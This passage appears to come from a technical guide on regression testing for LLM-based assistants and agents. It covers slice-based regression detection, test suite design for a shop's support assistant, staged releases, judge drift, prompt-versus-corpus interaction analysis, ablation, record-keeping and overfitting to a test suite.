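4. Classify each slice as worse, better or unchanged, using the change in the sample's failure rate and the share of the slice that was in the sample. A classifier learns to do this from earlier changes with known results.
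5. Rank the slices for further testing, with the worse ones first. Within each class, slices rank higher if the agent's way of working changed more in respects that predict success or failure.

CASPER never reads the edit itself. It infers from the sample where the edit made a difference. The researchers tried it on two prompt revisions that the agent's developers had made, using the same model before and after:

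| Revision | Problems solved | Slices that got worse | Share of those that CASPER recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rules for submitting finished work | 56.4% → 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 88% |
| Tool calls instead of typed commands | 37.8% → 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 75% |

The second revision was a large improvement overall, but a fifth of the slices got worse. At these recognition rates, CASPER would miss about three regressed slices after each revision.

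Sampling one case per slice takes 52 or 60 runs instead of 500, and sampling four takes 208 or 240. The operator then has to run the remaining cases in the suspicious slices, so the total saving depends on how many slices look suspicious. CASPER's ranking also placed regressed slices earlier than a random order did. For the two prompt revisions, a score summarizing how many regressions an engineer finds at each stage of the list was 27% to 49% higher with CASPER's ranking.

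Muse and colleagues probably counted too many slices as regressed, because they treated any rise in a slice's failure rate as a regression, even one extra failure. They had also grouped the cases by whether the old release solved them, so a typical slice contained either only solved cases or only failed ones. A slice of only solved cases cannot improve, so run-to-run variation alone could make it look worse.

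CASPER also needs detailed logs, features designed for the task, and earlier changes to learn from. The paper leaves retrieval changes for future work. A team with a few hundred short test questions would probably do better to run them all.

### A suite for the support assistant

The online shop's suite could contain six kinds of cases:

| Kind of case | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Format and tool calls | A customer asks for a refund on a lost order | A program confirms that the assistant called the refund function once, with the right order number |
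| Quality | A confused customer describes two orders at once | An LLM judge applies written criteria |
| Refusals | A request for another customer's address, and a harmless question about the customer's own address | The shop reports the refusal rates for unsafe and harmless requests separately |
| Equal treatment | The same complaint under different names and in different languages | A program compares the decisions |
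| Past failures | A conversation in which the assistant wrongly promised a refund for an outside seller's product | The promise must not recur |
| Changed documents | "How long do I have to return shoes?" | A program compares the number of days with the current policy |

Programs should check everything they can, because they take few resources to run and apply the same standard every time. Testing requires several kinds of check because an edit can improve one behavior and harm another. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that additions to a prompt moved format compliance, the use of retrieved documents, and instruction following in different directions.

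Zhou suggests a separate test set for each of six risks: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, leaks of private data, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. The shop's table has no cases of deliberate misuse, so the shop should add some, such as a customer who pastes in fake instructions from a manager. To find missing topics, Ma and colleagues propose grouping questions by embedding and checking that the suite includes cases from every group.

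A test for a past failure has to reproduce the conditions that caused it, such as a hostile thread for Grok or a resumed session for Claude Code.

When a test question depends on a document, its expected answer should change with the document. If a shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, answering "30 days" after the change is a regression. The shop should therefore store each expected answer with the version of the document that supports it. It should also test questions that the edit should not affect, because a new page can displace the page that answers them from the search results.

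The shop should run the full suite after any change to the system prompt, tool descriptions, model, search method, sampling settings or reasoning effort. For small document updates, which may happen every day, it can test only the questions whose retrieved passages have changed. It should also run the full suite on a schedule, perhaps weekly, because a provider can change something without notice.

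### Releasing in stages

A test suite covers the problems someone anticipated, and customers will find others. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends two steps between the test suite and full release. In shadow testing, the operator copies live requests to the new release and records its answers without showing them to anyone. In a canary release, a small share of customers receives the new answers.

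Shadow testing runs the new release on real questions without risk to customers, as long as the shadow copy cannot issue real refunds. It works less well for long conversations, because a customer's second message responds to the old release's answer and may make no sense after the new release's answer.

A canary release tests the new version on real traffic. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests giving the new version 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and reverting it if results decline. The reason for this step, according to *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), is that a fix can do well on a curated test set but fail on unusual real documents.

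A canary can still miss rare faults. If the shop has 10,000 conversations a day, a 5% canary over two days covers 1,000 conversations. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not occurring among them. Increasing the share gradually over a longer period is safer for such faults.

Before the canary starts, the operator should decide what result will stop it and who has the authority to stop it, as *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends. Splitting traffic between the old and new versions may be enough for an agent that only summarizes text. An agent that issues refunds also needs limits on its actions, because restoring the old prompt does not recover money already paid out.

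### When the judge changes

A drop in judged quality can come from the judge. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested how much a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions. They gave five models an original judging prompt and four rewordings, for a total of 825 combinations of model, prompt, dataset and judging task. They measured agreement between the verdicts with kappa, which corrects for chance:

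κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8.

Repeating the same prompt to a judge at a temperature near zero gave a κ of 0.89. With different wordings, the paper's main figure is 0.24, although its breakdown by type of judge averages 0.40. Ten people who followed the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. However, repeating an unchanged prompt at a temperature of 0.7 gave only 0.39, so a judge at an ordinary temperature may lose as much consistency to chance as to wording.

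Rewording the judge's prompt can also change which system appears better. When judges ranked four models by the correctness of their answers, the models' positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings, though they never changed in one dialogue test. An operator should use the same judge prompt for both releases and check a close result with a second wording.

Subasic and colleagues recommend a majority vote among five wordings. Its results correlated with human scores at 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.54 to 0.55 for averaging the five scores. But the vote leaves out cases without a majority. When the researchers used the average score for those cases, the vote beat plain averaging on only one of three datasets. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from omitting disputed cases, which an operator could send to a person instead. Five wordings also cost five times as much as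 one, though a classifier that predicts when a single verdict is enough reduced this to about twice as much.

Replacing the judge's model can cause larger changes. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. They distinguish three effects, each with its own remedy:

- **All scores shift but their order stays the same.** Qwen 3.6 was mostly like this, scoring about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5. The operator can adjust the scores.
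- **The order changes.** No adjustment of the old scores can recover the new order, so the operator has to score the old answers again.
- **The judge stops distinguishing good from bad.** Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal. The operator should not use this judge for the task.

An average score would have made Mistral's failure look like greater leniency. The same version still distinguished good from bad in code reviews, so a judge needs testing on the product's own material. Zhang and Yang suggest checking a new version with about 200 judgments before using it to score anything important.

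A newer judge may be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, all five updates changed how strict the judge was, but not in a consistent direction. Updates can also happen without notice. *QuantiBias* (2026) found that a Gemini judge changed its labels within a day, although the researchers had changed nothing. They pinned the judge to one version and rescored the affected comparisons in a single batch.

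Rescoring old answers also separates a change in the judge from a change in the product. Suppose last month's release scored 4.2 out of 5 and the new one scores 3.9 today. The shop gives last month's saved answers to today's judge. Any change in their score comes from the judge, and the rest of the drop comes from the new release. If the saved answers now score 4.0, the judge accounts for 0.2 points of the drop and the release for 0.1.

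When an operator continuously monitors the judge with human-graded answers, as Li does, the monitor's accuracy depends on the number of these answers. In a simulation where only the judge had changed, Li's monitor identified the cause in all 60 runs when it used 200 graded answers and rescored one for every five new answers. When it used 50 graded answers and rescored one for every 20 new answers, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of the 60 runs.

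### Separating the prompt from the corpus

Suppose the shop changes its prompt and its documents in the same week, and the pass rate drops from 90% to 79%. To find the cause, it tests all four combinations:

| | Old corpus | New corpus |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt** | 90% | 88% |
| **New prompt** | 89% | 79% |

The new prompt alone costs 1 point and the new corpus alone costs 2. If the effects simply added up, the two together would score 87%. The interaction is the difference between the actual result and this sum:

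79 − 89 − 88 + 90 = −8

So 8 of the 11 lost points come from the combination. For example, the new prompt might tell the assistant to follow the most recent passage when two conflict, and the new corpus might include a temporary notice about holiday returns. Together they could make the assistant apply the holiday rule to every return.

Without all four results, the shop could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Restoring the old prompt would raise the score from 79% to 88%, and restoring the old corpus instead would raise it to 89%, so the prompt could look responsible for 9 points or the corpus for 10. The best repair may be to keep both changes and rewrite the rule about recent passages.

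Interactions are harder to measure than simple differences because they combine the errors of four pass rates instead of two. With 400 separate cases for each combination, the 95% interval for the 8-point interaction would run from about 1 to 15 points. Using the same cases for all four combinations usually narrows this interval. The number of combinations doubles with each additional change, so testing every combination of five changes would require 32 tests. Releasing changes separately, or testing only the combinations that seem likely to interact, requires fewer tests.

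Interactions also occur in practice, as Anthropic found with Claude Code's word limits. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes a new search-ranking design that seemed to have failed until the team changed a training setting inherited from the old design. The gain then rose from 0.068% to 0.159%. The paper also describes a limit of live testing, since the company's online experiment bundled many changes and the team could not attribute the result to any one of them.

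### Testing lines and replaying passages

If the prompt seems responsible, the shop can look for the line that causes the loss. It can remove each new line from the new prompt, or add each new line to the old prompt. These two tests can give different results, and the pattern is informative:

| Cause of the loss | Remove one line from the new prompt | Add one line to the old prompt |
|---|---|---|
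| Line A alone | Removing A restores the score | Adding A lowers the score |
| Either A or B is enough | Neither removal helps | Adding either lowers the score |
| A and B only together | Removing either restores the score | Neither addition lowers the score |

Ablation, which means removing one part of a prompt at a time, can make an essential line look unimportant, because removing it may rarely change the answer. In a small example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a prompt asked how long a puzzle would take, and the model answered five times with each part removed. Removing the instruction to convert units changed all five answers. Removing the puzzle's size and the workers' speeds changed only one, although the calculation was impossible without them. The model had guessed a small number of hours, and four of its guesses matched the original answer.

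An ablation result also depends on the rest of the prompt. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026), an agent that answered questions from a database scored 8.4 points lower with a query-translation tool than with a substitute. The gap grew to 12.3 points after the researchers removed detailed instructions and examples from both prompts. This increase could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08 for the drop in the score of the agent with the tool), but an operator should still repeat an old ablation before relying on it for a new prompt.

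Average effects can hide exceptions. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) removed or replaced four parts of optimized prompts on five datasets. All four ablations lowered scores on average, but one of them raised the score by 0.021 on one dataset.

If the corpus seems responsible, the shop can give the new release the stored passages that the old search returned for the same question. If the answer is correct again, the new search results caused the error. The shop can then swap back one passage at a time to identify the document responsible. In the refund example, restoring the missing exception for outside sellers would correct the answer.

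The shop should replay stored tool results as well, because an order that was missing last week may have arrived since. Replay is less useful for an agent that writes its own search queries, since the new release may search for something the old one never looked up. Replay also bypasses the live search, so it cannot test a repair to the search.

### What to record

None of these comparisons is possible if the shop cannot rebuild the old release. For every release and test run, it should save:

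- the complete prompt as the model received it, including tool descriptions and automatic insertions such as the date
- the documents, the rule for splitting them, the embedding model, any reranker and the number of passages retrieved
- the model's exact version, the provider, the sampling settings, the reasoning effort and the length limit
- the test cases and the judge's version, prompt and settings
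- all answers, retrieved passages, tool calls and tool results

A hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, helps to keep track of these files because practically any edit changes it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends recording the hashes of the old and new versions for each canary release, along with its start and end times, the amount of traffic, the measurements, any alarms and the reason for any reversal. The shop has to keep the files too, since a hash cannot restore a lost one.

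Some parts of a release may be impossible to preserve. A provider can retire a model, and a website can change before anyone copies it. If the shop has saved the old release's answers, it can still score them again, but it can't ask that release new questions.

### Costs and tuning to the suite

Judging answers to short questions is cheap. Running 400 cases three times on both releases produces 2,400 answers. At the price Li measured for a strong judge, about $0.00156 per verdict, judging them all would cost less than $4, or about $19 with five wordings. Generating the answers costs extra, and much more if an agent works on each case for several minutes. The larger expense is probably staff time to write cases, grade examples and read the flips.

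Repeatedly using the same suite to improve a prompt creates a more serious problem. Suppose engineers try 20 prompts that all have a true pass rate of 90%. If the prompts' results on 400 cases vary independently, the best will score about 93% on average by luck alone. The engineers would choose it and report an improvement that customers would not see.

Engineers can also accidentally fit a prompt to the test suite by adding a rule or an example for each failed case. Claude Fable 5.1 copied its answer to the birthday-banner request from its prompt, so a test with that request would reveal little about how the model handles other cartoon characters.

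The shop can reduce this risk by keeping some test cases away from the people who write the prompts and running them only on the chosen version. If the engineers use failures on those cases to revise that version, the cases have become part of the tuning, and the next version needs new ones. The shop can take these from recent customer conversations after removing personal data.
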